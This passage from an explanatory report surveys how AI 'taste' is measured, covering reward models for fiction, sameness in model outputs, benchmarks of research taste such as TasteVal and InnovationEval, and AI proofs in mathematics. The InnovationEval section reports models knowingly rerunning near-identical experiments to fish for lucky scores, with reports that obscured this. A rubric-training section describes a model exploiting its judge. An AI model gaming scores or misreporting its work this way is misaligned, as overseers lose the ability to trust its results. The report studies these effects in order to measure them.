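This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent ones for testing. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula, picked the more popular story in 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose models, scored 73% without training on the votes. Cleaning the data mattered more than having a lot of it. A smaller reward model trained on about a million pairs, without the balancing for length, levelled off at 70% and strongly favoured longer stories.

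The team then had two OpenAI models write new stories for 40 of the prompts, and asked 46 people to compare the story the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The readers generally preferred the higher-scoring story. This was a lenient test, since the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. Votes on Reddit also reflect a particular taste. When the team read 50 pairs, the winners often had a surprise twist or a clever punchline, so a model trained on these scores might learn to end every story with a twist.

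*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of paragraphs, before and after an expert's edit, instead of on votes. A reward model learns little from a choice between two bad paragraphs, but an expert's edit is usually better than the original. The best reward model matched people's choices 74% of the time on a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons, where general-purpose models did little better than guessing. One language model ranked its own paragraph above one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

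The team also generated several revisions of a draft and used the reward model to choose among them. Nine experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point out of ten. Much higher agreement may not be possible, because the writers who judged imitations of famous authors agreed with one another only about 70% of the time.

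### Judging prose without errors

A reward model can score well on such tests by spotting mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and elsewhere, used 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts without serious errors or large differences in length. In each pair, at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text. Four standard reward models, which output only a number, chose that text 52.7% of the time on average. General-purpose models did about as well, at 53.9%. The researchers conclude that current reward models mainly detect errors and don't recognise creativity or style.

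The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence has some problems. One of the four reward models, Nvidia's AceMath, was designed for mathematics. The paper also reports the same English scores for AceMath and another reward model in seven of the eight genres, and the same average, which is almost certainly a copying error.

Three reward models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing did better. The best reached 81.8% in English, the figure the paper emphasises, but the three averaged about 65% across both languages. In the Reddit experiment, however, reasoning lowered accuracy to 72%. A simpler explanation for the different results is that the Reddit and editing teams trained their reward models on judgements of writing, while the standard ones had learned from more general preferences.

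### Writing for the judge

Over-optimisation can affect stories too. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a small model trained to write stories with rubric scores as its reward. Its repetition score, which measures repeated phrases, rose from 11.5 to 13.6. Scraps of non-English text and stray symbols also appeared in its stories, evidently because the judge didn't penalise them enough. When the researchers compared stories in pairs and used a curriculum, or planned order of training, the repetition score fell to 7.5, below its starting value. Training on a judge's opinions therefore doesn't have to make prose repetitive. But repetition is easy to count, and a model could learn other tricks that nobody measures.

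Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, asked whether preference training also changes a model's taste as a judge. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models from pretraining through direct preference optimisation. The models' stories became more predictable. When measured by a model from the other family, one family's stories became 7% to 9% less surprising per token, and the other's became about 24% less surprising.

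As judges, the same models shifted towards predictable stories by only about 5 points at most. But story length and the order of the two stories influenced them more than before training. When asked which of two texts was more creative, the trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order. Larger models may well do better, but any company that uses a model as a judge could include some scrambled stories as a simple check.

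### Learning from books instead of scores

The most impressive results so far didn't use a taste score. In the experiment where trained writers came to prefer AI imitations of well-known authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the passages from the descriptions. The loss measured how well the model predicted the author's next words, so training didn't use any judge's opinion.

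Expert readers who were shown an original passage judged the fine-tuned model's imitation closer in style than the human one about 74% of the time. Experts and general readers combined preferred the AI's writing on quality in more than half the comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. The median cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author. Imitations were no better for authors with more books.

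Fine-tuning also seems to have removed the usual signs of AI writing. A detection program flagged 97% of passages from the ordinary models as AI-written, but only 3% from the fine-tuned ones. Experts had tended to dislike the passages it flagged, and clichés explained about 16% of that link before fine-tuning but almost none afterwards.

The clichés in ordinary models' writing therefore don't reflect a limit of the technology. But the passages were at most 450 words long, and each model imitated a style that an author had already developed, so the experiment can't show whether a model could develop a good style of its own.

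Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers who had served as judges, after telling them that they had preferred AI text. Many lost confidence in their judgement, and some began to define good writing by its process and intention instead of its quality on the page. A company that relies on experts may therefore get different verdicts once the experts know which text is AI-written.

### Effects that wear out

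In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains how prose can impress raters and still be bad. He draws on the blogger nostalgebraist's analysis of fiction by the Chinese model R1 and an experimental OpenAI model. The stories were full of what nostalgebraist calls "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that grab attention immediately. In one story, a jar of someone's laughter shatters and the sound lies on the floor "like liquid amber". Many of these phrases combine something abstract with something physical, and the same shadows, echoes and whispers appear in story after story.

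Alexander guesses that both models learned from the ratings of people with little training. A model of limited ability, under strong pressure to please such raters, would learn a few effects that are easy to produce and work at first sight. Each effect can be good in moderation, but readers who meet it every few sentences notice the trick and tire of it. He thinks this is what bad taste is in general, and he sees the same pattern in Kenyan school exams, where pupils memorised "wow words" to impress the examiners.

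*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) measured this kind of overuse in 1.1 million poems by 16 openly available models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". In each model's poems, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of the rhymes, compared with about 12% in 1,442 published human poems. Part of that gap exists because the models' collections are larger. A larger collection contains more rare rhymes, so its top 1% includes more pairs.

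Each model rhymed thousands of different words, so a small vocabulary can't explain why the models relied so heavily on a few. Their habits also differed. Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Matthews and Hamilton tested only finished models, so they can't say whether preference training caused the habits.

If Alexander is right, experts like AI prose less than general readers do because they have read more and have already tired of the easy effects. General readers would then move towards the experts' view after reading enough AI prose. But Alexander doubts that the experts are better off. His young daughter gets more joy from a song called "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers getting from anything. A company could reasonably keep the easy effects for people who read one AI story a year, but not for people who read AI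 prose every day.

### Why one score makes outputs alike

The essayist Gwern argues that optimising a single quality score produces sameness even when the raters have excellent taste. People like different things, and a score that averages their preferences can favour a bland style, as in the example with two groups of readers. Replacing the public with professional editors only changes whose preferences the company averages. Gwern also asked people at two AI companies how much of the variation in their ratings came from personal taste, and they didn't know.

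A reward model can narrow a model's outputs even if it predicts people's choices perfectly. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the best possible result of reinforcement learning makes the probability of each output proportional to

(original probability) × exp(score / β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 40% of its metaphors and to various other things in the rest. Suppose also that the river scores 1 point higher than each of the others, which means that about 73% of people would choose it over any one of them.

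| Penalty weight (β) | Metaphors that use a river |
|---|---|
| Before training | 40% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 97% |

With a weak penalty, a preference that about a quarter of people don't share determines almost every answer. A rater who sees one pair of answers at a time can't notice this, because each river metaphor may be good on its own.

People widely agree about which prose is terrible, so a single score can still remove the worst writing. In the table, a stronger penalty keeps more variety but lowers the score somewhat.

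### How similar are the models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote word-for-word the same motto for a self-help page.

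*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similarity of 0.8 is less remarkable than it sounds. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but answers to the same request share a topic, a form and a rough length. Even when two answers express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their similarity is typically about 0.7, and it exceeds 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. The answers that Jiang and colleagues collected exceed 0.8 two to three times as often. The effect is real but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

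Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model read the metaphors and record what each one compared time to. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river, compared with 90.2% in 2,150 of the original answers. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human answers might be repetitive too. The team tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them. Without a reliable human sample, we can't tell how much narrower the models' answers are than people's.

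Jiang and colleagues also tested how well reward models handle disagreement, using 25 ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models matched the average rating less well when raters disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. Jiang and colleagues think this leads training to favour one of several equally good answers. They may be right, but the test can't establish this, because any predictor looks worse when the answers differ little in quality.

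None of this evidence shows that preference training is the main cause, since different companies' models also learn from much of the same text. Nik Khah and Bahreini's before-and-after comparison is more direct evidence, because it shows stories becoming more predictable as training proceeds.

### Designs that look finished

Web design seems to be both improving and converging. The designer and investor Ben Blumenrose told Fast Company that AI-generated sites are "five times better" than a year earlier, but he can still recognise them by their pill-shaped elements, floating dashboards and constant colour gradients. The magazine also reports that the look of Anthropic's Claude Design, launched in April, is spreading across the internet. These are impressions, as nobody quoted in the article had counted how many sites look this way.

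*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six image models with award-winning designers. Its 403 briefs, based on winning posters, packaging, books and other work, gave the purpose and the essential facts but generally left the appearance open. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored the models' images and the winning designs out of ten, without being told which were which. These are the average scores for the 100 poster briefs.

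| Quality | Award-winning posters | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of the theme | 8.04 | 7.79 to 8.27 |
| Originality | 7.72 | 6.15 to 7.14 |
| Visual organisation | 7.01 | 7.59 to 8.29 |
| Aesthetic expression | 8.23 | 7.85 to 8.32 |
| Finish | 8.04 | 7.49 to 8.40 |

All six models produced posters that were better organised but less original than the award-winning ones. Their posters were also less original on the other 303 briefs. But one model, ArtArk, beat the award-winning posters overall, by 79.6 to 78.3 out of 100, because originality counted for only 30% of the total. The award-winning posters would lead if originality counted for more than about 43%. A company that trained a model on this total could therefore outscore award-winning posters through better organisation alone.

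There is some reason to doubt the overall ranking. No designers took part in the scoring, and the account that hosts the benchmark's code is called ArtArk-AI. The judge also gave an award-winning poster for a swimming parade in Vienna 67 points and ArtArk's version 82.5, so it may give more weight to tidiness than the award's jury did. The gap in originality is more believable, because it appeared for every model even though this judge often scored the models' work higher in other respects. Still, juries probably choose winners partly for originality, so an ordinary professional designer might not beat the models by as much.

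### The market for taste

Demand for expert judgements has created an industry. Fast Company reports that Taste Labs has raised $18.5 million to collect them, starting with design. Contra offers AI developers access to a network of more than 1.7 million creative professionals. The design software company Figma trains on examples its own designers have picked as "good" or "great". Krea, which makes image and video generators, has gathered millions of references for film styles, printing techniques and building materials, and gets feedback from the architecture firm Henning Larsen.

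AI companies also do some of this work. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta used rubrics aligned with human experts as a reward to improve the writing of AI research agents.

How these firms manage their experts may affect how varied the results are. Nick Heiner of Surge says that some experts review others' work, and reviewers who do it badly lose their position. This should catch careless people, but it could also push out those with unusual taste if the company treats disagreement as a sign of poor work. Figma, by contrast, says it trains for variety as well as overall quality.

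### Ways to keep some variety

A company could reward a model for giving answers that differ from its other answers to the same request. The reward would have to be limited to good answers, because nonsense would also differ from the other answers.

A simpler approach is to change the request. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of answers with an identifiable idea. But the share of all answers with no identifiable idea rose from 20% to at least 39%, and the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase. The team didn't test whether the metaphors were good, so some of the new variety may have been confusion.

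Using several judges makes it harder for a model to exploit one judge's weakness, but it doesn't by itself prevent sameness. If the company averages the judges' scores, it is still training the model on a single score. Picking a judge at random for each answer has the same effect, because a model that isn't told who the judge will be does best with answers that score highest on average. To prevent sameness, the company would have to tell the model whose taste to write for, or train several distinct styles. Either approach requires a record of who gave each rating, which Gwern says many datasets discard.

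Raters could read twenty passages by each model before comparing new ones, which might help with effects that wear off with repetition. If Alexander is right, flashy phrases would then lose much of their advantage. Reading twenty 300-word passages takes about 24 minutes and would cost $20 to $100 at the hourly rates that Contra quotes, but each rater could then make many comparisons.

### Testing for better work

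Researchers could test whether training on taste produces better writing by training four copies of an open model. One would learn from general readers' choices, one from experts' first impressions, and one from experts' choices after repeated exposure. The fourth would learn from a wide range of good books, with no score. A new group of experts, some from a different literary tradition, would then compare each copy's stories with the original model's, first without preparation and again after reading twenty stories by each of the two models.

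If a copy really writes better, the new experts should prefer it about as often as the experts who supplied the training data, and still prefer it after twenty stories. If it has only learned the signs of good writing, its lead should shrink or disappear. The researchers should test versions saved at several points in training, because a copy might improve at first and later rely on tricks.

They should also ask human writers to answer the same prompts under supervision, so that nobody can use AI. Counting how often the most common idea appears in each set of answers would show whether the copies have a narrower range of ideas than people, which could be true even of a copy that wins every comparison.

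## Can research taste be measured, or only success on a metric?

Research taste is the judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and what results mean. It might be easier to measure than taste in prose, because anyone can check the result of an experiment, while only readers can say whether a story is good. The most thorough attempt so far, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts at choosing experiments in AI research. The best model beat the experts, but critics question whether it won through taste or through skill at raising a score.

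### One agent chooses and another codes

A good experiment can fail because of a programming error, so the team separated choosing experiments from coding them. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and can't write or run code for them. A second model, the Coder, writes and runs the code and reports what happened, without suggesting explanations or next steps. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and the human experts used it too, so differences in score should come from the choice of experiments. The split doesn't seem to distort the results, because Opus 4.8 scored about the same whether it acted only as the Researcher or also wrote all the code.

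The eight tasks include choosing training data and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that models can't train on them, but they published one unused task. In it, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages to train a small language model. The score is that model's average loss on good text, with every language counting equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share means repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher has to decide whether to test that repetition, a spam filter or something else first.

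Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia processor for AI, and 120 hours overall. Whenever an experiment produced a model to score, the Researcher saw its score on a validation set, but the final result came from a test set that the Researcher never saw. Each model made six attempts per task. At least two experts also attempted each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, and the best attempt by an expert became the human baseline. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

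### Twice the taste, or 14% better

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by the computing time it saves. If the expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2x, and they say it has twice the experimental taste. Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so they compare the time each took to reach the weaker attempt's final score. They then take a geometric mean over attempts and tasks, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average to 1x.

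They also report how good the final result was, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The 95% interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably beat the experts, though perhaps only slightly. Astra's interval runs from 0.77 to 3.02, so it may be no better than the experts. The comparison disadvantages the models in one respect, because it sets their average attempt against the best human one. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

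Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

The two measures can differ this much because progress on a task slows down. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to the expert's score, which reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that is 0.1 ahead throughout reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. Its final result is 10% better, but its compute multiplier is 2x because it matches the expert's final score in half the time. With a lead of 0.2, the multiplier would be 4x. Opus 5.5's actual figures, 14% and 2.3x, roughly fit this pattern.

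A company short of processors may be right to care more about the time saved. But "twice the taste" suggests a much larger difference in judgement than a 14% better result does, and the three-month doubling time depends heavily on measuring taste in hours.

### What the definition includes and the test leaves out

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it tests only design and interpretation. They acknowledge this and call what they measure "experimental" taste.

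The problems are also unusually convenient because scoring typically takes less than ten minutes with little noise, one processor is enough, and the validation set comes from the same source as the test set. The score also defines progress in advance, whereas in most research someone first has to decide what would count as progress.

The omission matters most when people use the results to forecast AI progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into the AI Futures Model, which estimates when AI might surpass people. With that rate, the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes AI research speed up at an ever faster rate rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that models get better at choosing problems as quickly as they get better at designing experiments.

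### Is it only metric optimisation?

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the two researchers behind the theorem about incomplete targets, objects that TasteVal measures how well a Researcher optimises a metric. On this view, a Researcher that tries changes and keeps whatever raises the validation score needs persistence and a good memory for published methods, but not taste.

Some of TasteVal's results support this. A model sorted 540 of the final submissions by originality. Most tuned a known recipe or combined published components, a few changed a component, and none contained an invention. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts didn't find one either. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that progress on their tasks has come from "shallow and moderate optimization" and might slow if further gains require new ideas.

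However, the human submissions contained no inventions either. By the same classification, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% had a changed component. The models' lack of invention therefore doesn't show that they had less taste than the experts. These tasks may not call for invention, or 40 hours may be too short for it.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives a clearer example of success on a metric that didn't fully carry over. The project studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. A group of Claude agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses.

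The best defence of TasteVal is an experiment in which the team hid the score. For four of the tasks, the Researcher had no validation set or scores, and knew only that its result would be scored by an unspecified method. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, both drops could be due to chance.

Hiding the score hurt the models far less than it should have if they had only been climbing it. In almost every attempt, they built their own tests instead. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which often predicted the final score poorly. Choosing a good measure of progress takes judgement, and Opus 5.0 was evidently better at it. Its lead over Opus 4.5 was about nine to one, much as before. The experts didn't attempt this version,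 so nobody knows how much hiding the score would have hurt them.

The number of experiments is also evidence against blind trial and error. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 per attempt and the experts about 49, although at least one other model, Claude Fable 5.1, packed several training runs into each experiment. Researchers who can predict results can also skip experiments that would fail. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing them. The best model closed about half the gap in accuracy between a crude guess (that the next score would equal the last one) and the limit set by random variation.

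The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

The defence shows that TasteVal measures some judgement, since a visible score indicates which of two finished solutions is better but not which experiment to try next. Hadfield-Menell's objection is stronger against any claim about research taste as a whole, because even in the hidden version someone else chose the problem and a fixed score decided who won. Anthropic would reply that most research is work of this kind. It argues in its essay that inventions such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that people make most progress in between by scaling something up, seeing what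 breaks and fixing it.

### Comparing models with what researchers did next

Researchers need another standard to test the choice of problems. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the papers that people went on to publish. They gave models the literature in four areas of AI up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with papers from January to August 2026.

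A model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another step checked, heading by heading, whether any similar proposal agreed with a given paper. Agreement on a research plan counted for more than agreement on the type of contribution because it is rarer. The team scored the 2026 papers against one another in the same way to get a human baseline.

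The models reached 26% of the human level for the literature they cited and 18% for ideas. They often found the problems researchers were working on but rarely their specific approaches. Using up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

A proposal that no paper matches could be a brilliant idea that everybody missed. Zhong and colleagues checked this by asking experts to judge proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest, so most were probably weaker ideas. But the papers had an advantage, because researchers tend to publish the projects that worked.

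In machine learning systems, the human level is only 13.56%, which is how the 2026 papers scored against one another, so good researchers mostly don't have the same ideas. The measure also ranks some models oddly. When the agents could read one another's proposals in that field, Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, scored 5.95%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, scored 2.32%. This may be because vaguer proposals match more papers. A high score doesn't obviously mean better taste, and a model that perfectly imitated the research community would never propose anything the community had overlooked.

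TastyBench, a small project from December 2025, tested models' research taste against citations. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. It then asked models which of two ideas was better, turned the answers into a ranking and compared it with the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when told to aim only for citations.

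The creators concluded that the models' taste wasn't superhuman but declined to say it was worse than people's. They hadn't tested any people, and they doubted that citation speed was a good measure of a paper's value. Citations also depend partly on how well known a paper's authors are.

### Rediscovering a method and choosing a next step

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can make a whole discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a better training method. The baseline for comparison was SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

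Fable's method didn't help. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but only 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training. It also seems to have copied older methods. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored well by luck, and both knew that this would inflate their results. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). This was optimising a metric without research taste, and the models' reports made it hard to spot.

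InnovationEval doesn't isolate taste, though. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial reimplementation, while Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad results. So part of the difficulty was carrying out an idea, a step TasteVal leaves to the Coder.

Anthropic tested much smaller decisions. In sessions from early 2026 where its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, it found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and the later Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

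Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice turned out badly, so these percentages don't mean that the model has better judgement overall. The company reports in a footnote that on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, more than about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to turn out badly for the model to beat them overall. This comparison may understate the model's judgement, because it is hard to improve on a good move. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since every model faced the same moments.

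### Why the measures disagree

A model can beat experts on TasteVal and fall far behind researchers on IdeaTaste partly because the two benchmarks test different skills. Hall and Myers (2026) tested both skills in one study, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* Nineteen models proposed studies of American politics, and graders compared each proposal with a summary of a published paper by the political scientist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. The graders separately judged how convincingly each design would answer its question and how much people would learn from the answer.

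GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models from 2026 won more often than they lost. The new models mostly still lost on the value of the question. This fits the pattern elsewhere, where models are strong at designing a study and weaker at deciding what to study. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes a similar experience. Claude found links between calculations in a dozen fields, and many were correct but of little scientific interest until experts in those fields steered the work.

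The human graders in the politics study did not consistently agree about which questions were valuable. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question is a meaningful concept in their field. If it isn't, models can't be said to lack the ability to judge it. But the disagreement could be noise, which a larger panel would average out.

Having a score to aim at matters too. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton gave Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from *Nature*. The system ran hundreds of experiments competently, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too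 leniently.

On TasteVal, the same model was close to the best experts, at 0.84x. The contrast is suggestive, but there were only two papers, the grades also covered the writing, and authors may be hard on a rival to their own work. Some experts also thought better software around the model would fix part of the problem.

The human baselines also differ. TasteVal uses the best of a few experts on an assigned problem. InnovationEval uses a published success and leaves out the researchers who looked for a better method and didn't find one, so most human experts might fail it too. Anthropic's main test uses moments when people went wrong. The models differ too, since IdeaTaste included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, while TasteVal's best results come from the largest.

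Measures that rely on opinion also have problems. In the TASTE study of safety proposals, the experts often disagreed. Replacing experts with a model doesn't solve this. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes in the set-up can produce very different verdicts on whether an idea is new. *MLRC-Bench*, which tests research agents on seven machine learning competitions, found that the methods a model judged innovative often did not perform well.

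### Beauty as a guide

Some researchers would say that all these tests miss the most important part of taste. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that his own taste involves looking for "beauty, simplicity, elegance, correct inspiration from the brain". He thinks the more of these an idea has, the more confident a researcher can be in it before the evidence is available.

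This kind of confidence would matter most when an experiment fails. The idea may be wrong, or the code may have a bug, and the result alone often doesn't show which. A researcher who trusted every score would drop good ideas too early, as Fable 5.1 may have done with SDPO, while one who trusted beauty too much would spend years on a bad idea. Sutskever's successes are weak evidence that beauty is a good guide, because we seldom hear from people whose beautiful ideas came to nothing. Researchers could test whether it is by rating ideas for elegance before anyone tries them, then checking whether the elegant ones did better.

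In the same interview, quoted in *Ilya Sutskever Spills the Beans on AGI*, Sutskever said he was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while "the economic impact seems to be dramatically behind". The models' lack of taste could explain part of that gap, but so could the time businesses need to adopt a new tool. He was also speaking before the release of any model that matched TasteVal's experts.

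### Separating taste from metric optimisation

A better test would run the experiments that people and models reject as well as the ones they choose. Researchers could collect 40 proposals in one field, half from people and half from models, and rewrite them in a common style. Experts and models would each pick the five most worth pursuing, with no score to guide them. A fixed Coder would then carry out all 40. At TasteVal's average cost for Opus 5.5, this would cost about $11,000, not much more than one attempt by a human expert.

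Suppose 8 of the 40 lead to a result that still holds on new data and larger models. Somebody choosing at random would pick one of them on average, and three or more only about 5% of the time. A judge who found three or more in field after field would have an ability that can't come from optimizing a score. Whether the results matter is harder to establish. Experts could judge that a year later, without knowing who had picked what, and their verdicts could be compared with the number of other teams that had built on each result.

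The experts should also attempt TasteVal's tasks with the score hidden, which only models have done so far. If a model's lead over the experts shrank or disappeared without the score, much of that lead came from optimising the metric.

The most direct test would give the Researcher a misleading score. In the nine-language task, the organisers could fill the validation set with advertising and tell the Researcher that the aim is a model that writes good prose in each language. Choosing more advertisements would then improve the score and make the model worse. A Researcher with taste would read some of the text, notice the problem and stop trusting the score, rather than choose more advertisements to raise it. The organisers should check separately whether it noticed the problem and what it did next, because in InnovationEval both models recognised that their reruns would inflate the score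 and carried on.

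## What does a perfect test of correctness leave out of mathematics?

The models in InnovationEval improved their results by repeating nearly identical runs until one scored well by luck. That wouldn't work in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof and will reject a wrong one however often a model submits it. So if mathematicians still find something missing from AI proofs, the reason can't be an unreliable test of correctness.

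### How a computer checks a proof

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a formal proof as a list of statements that ends with the theorem (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). Each statement must be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones, so if "A" and "A implies B" are both on the list, "B" may come next. A reader can check such a list one step at a time, without insight.

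Lean, a widely used proof checker, has a richer set of rules but works on the same principle. The user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. For example, to prove that the square of an odd number is odd, the user can write the number as 2k + 1 and its square as 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is one more than an even number. Lean accepts the proof only if the algebra is right.

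A company can turn this into a reward signal by giving a model 1 point for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *Math 2.0* (2026), the slides for an October lecture, why AI companies have put so much work into mathematics. Mathematicians agree on whether a proof is correct even when they disagree about which theorems are interesting. A model also needs no physical experiments and can learn from an enormous digital literature.

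A pass-or-fail reward gives a near miss the same score as nonsense. But Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how people can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them with confidence. A model could therefore earn credit for each piece it solves.

Training too hard against a reward model eventually produces answers that only look good. This can't happen with a proof checker such as Lean, because it tests only whether each step is logically valid. But the problem may be translated into Lean incorrectly. For non-negative whole numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a careless translation of a conjecture could be much easier to prove than the original. Somebody has to read the translated statement to check it, though it is usually far shorter than the proof.

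### What AI proved in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed (AIAIAI.FYI summarises the news reports).

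OpenAI had also published 722 papers on a single day in October, according to The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* (2026). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems in the release, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, and 42% of the 372 came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. They put the average computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

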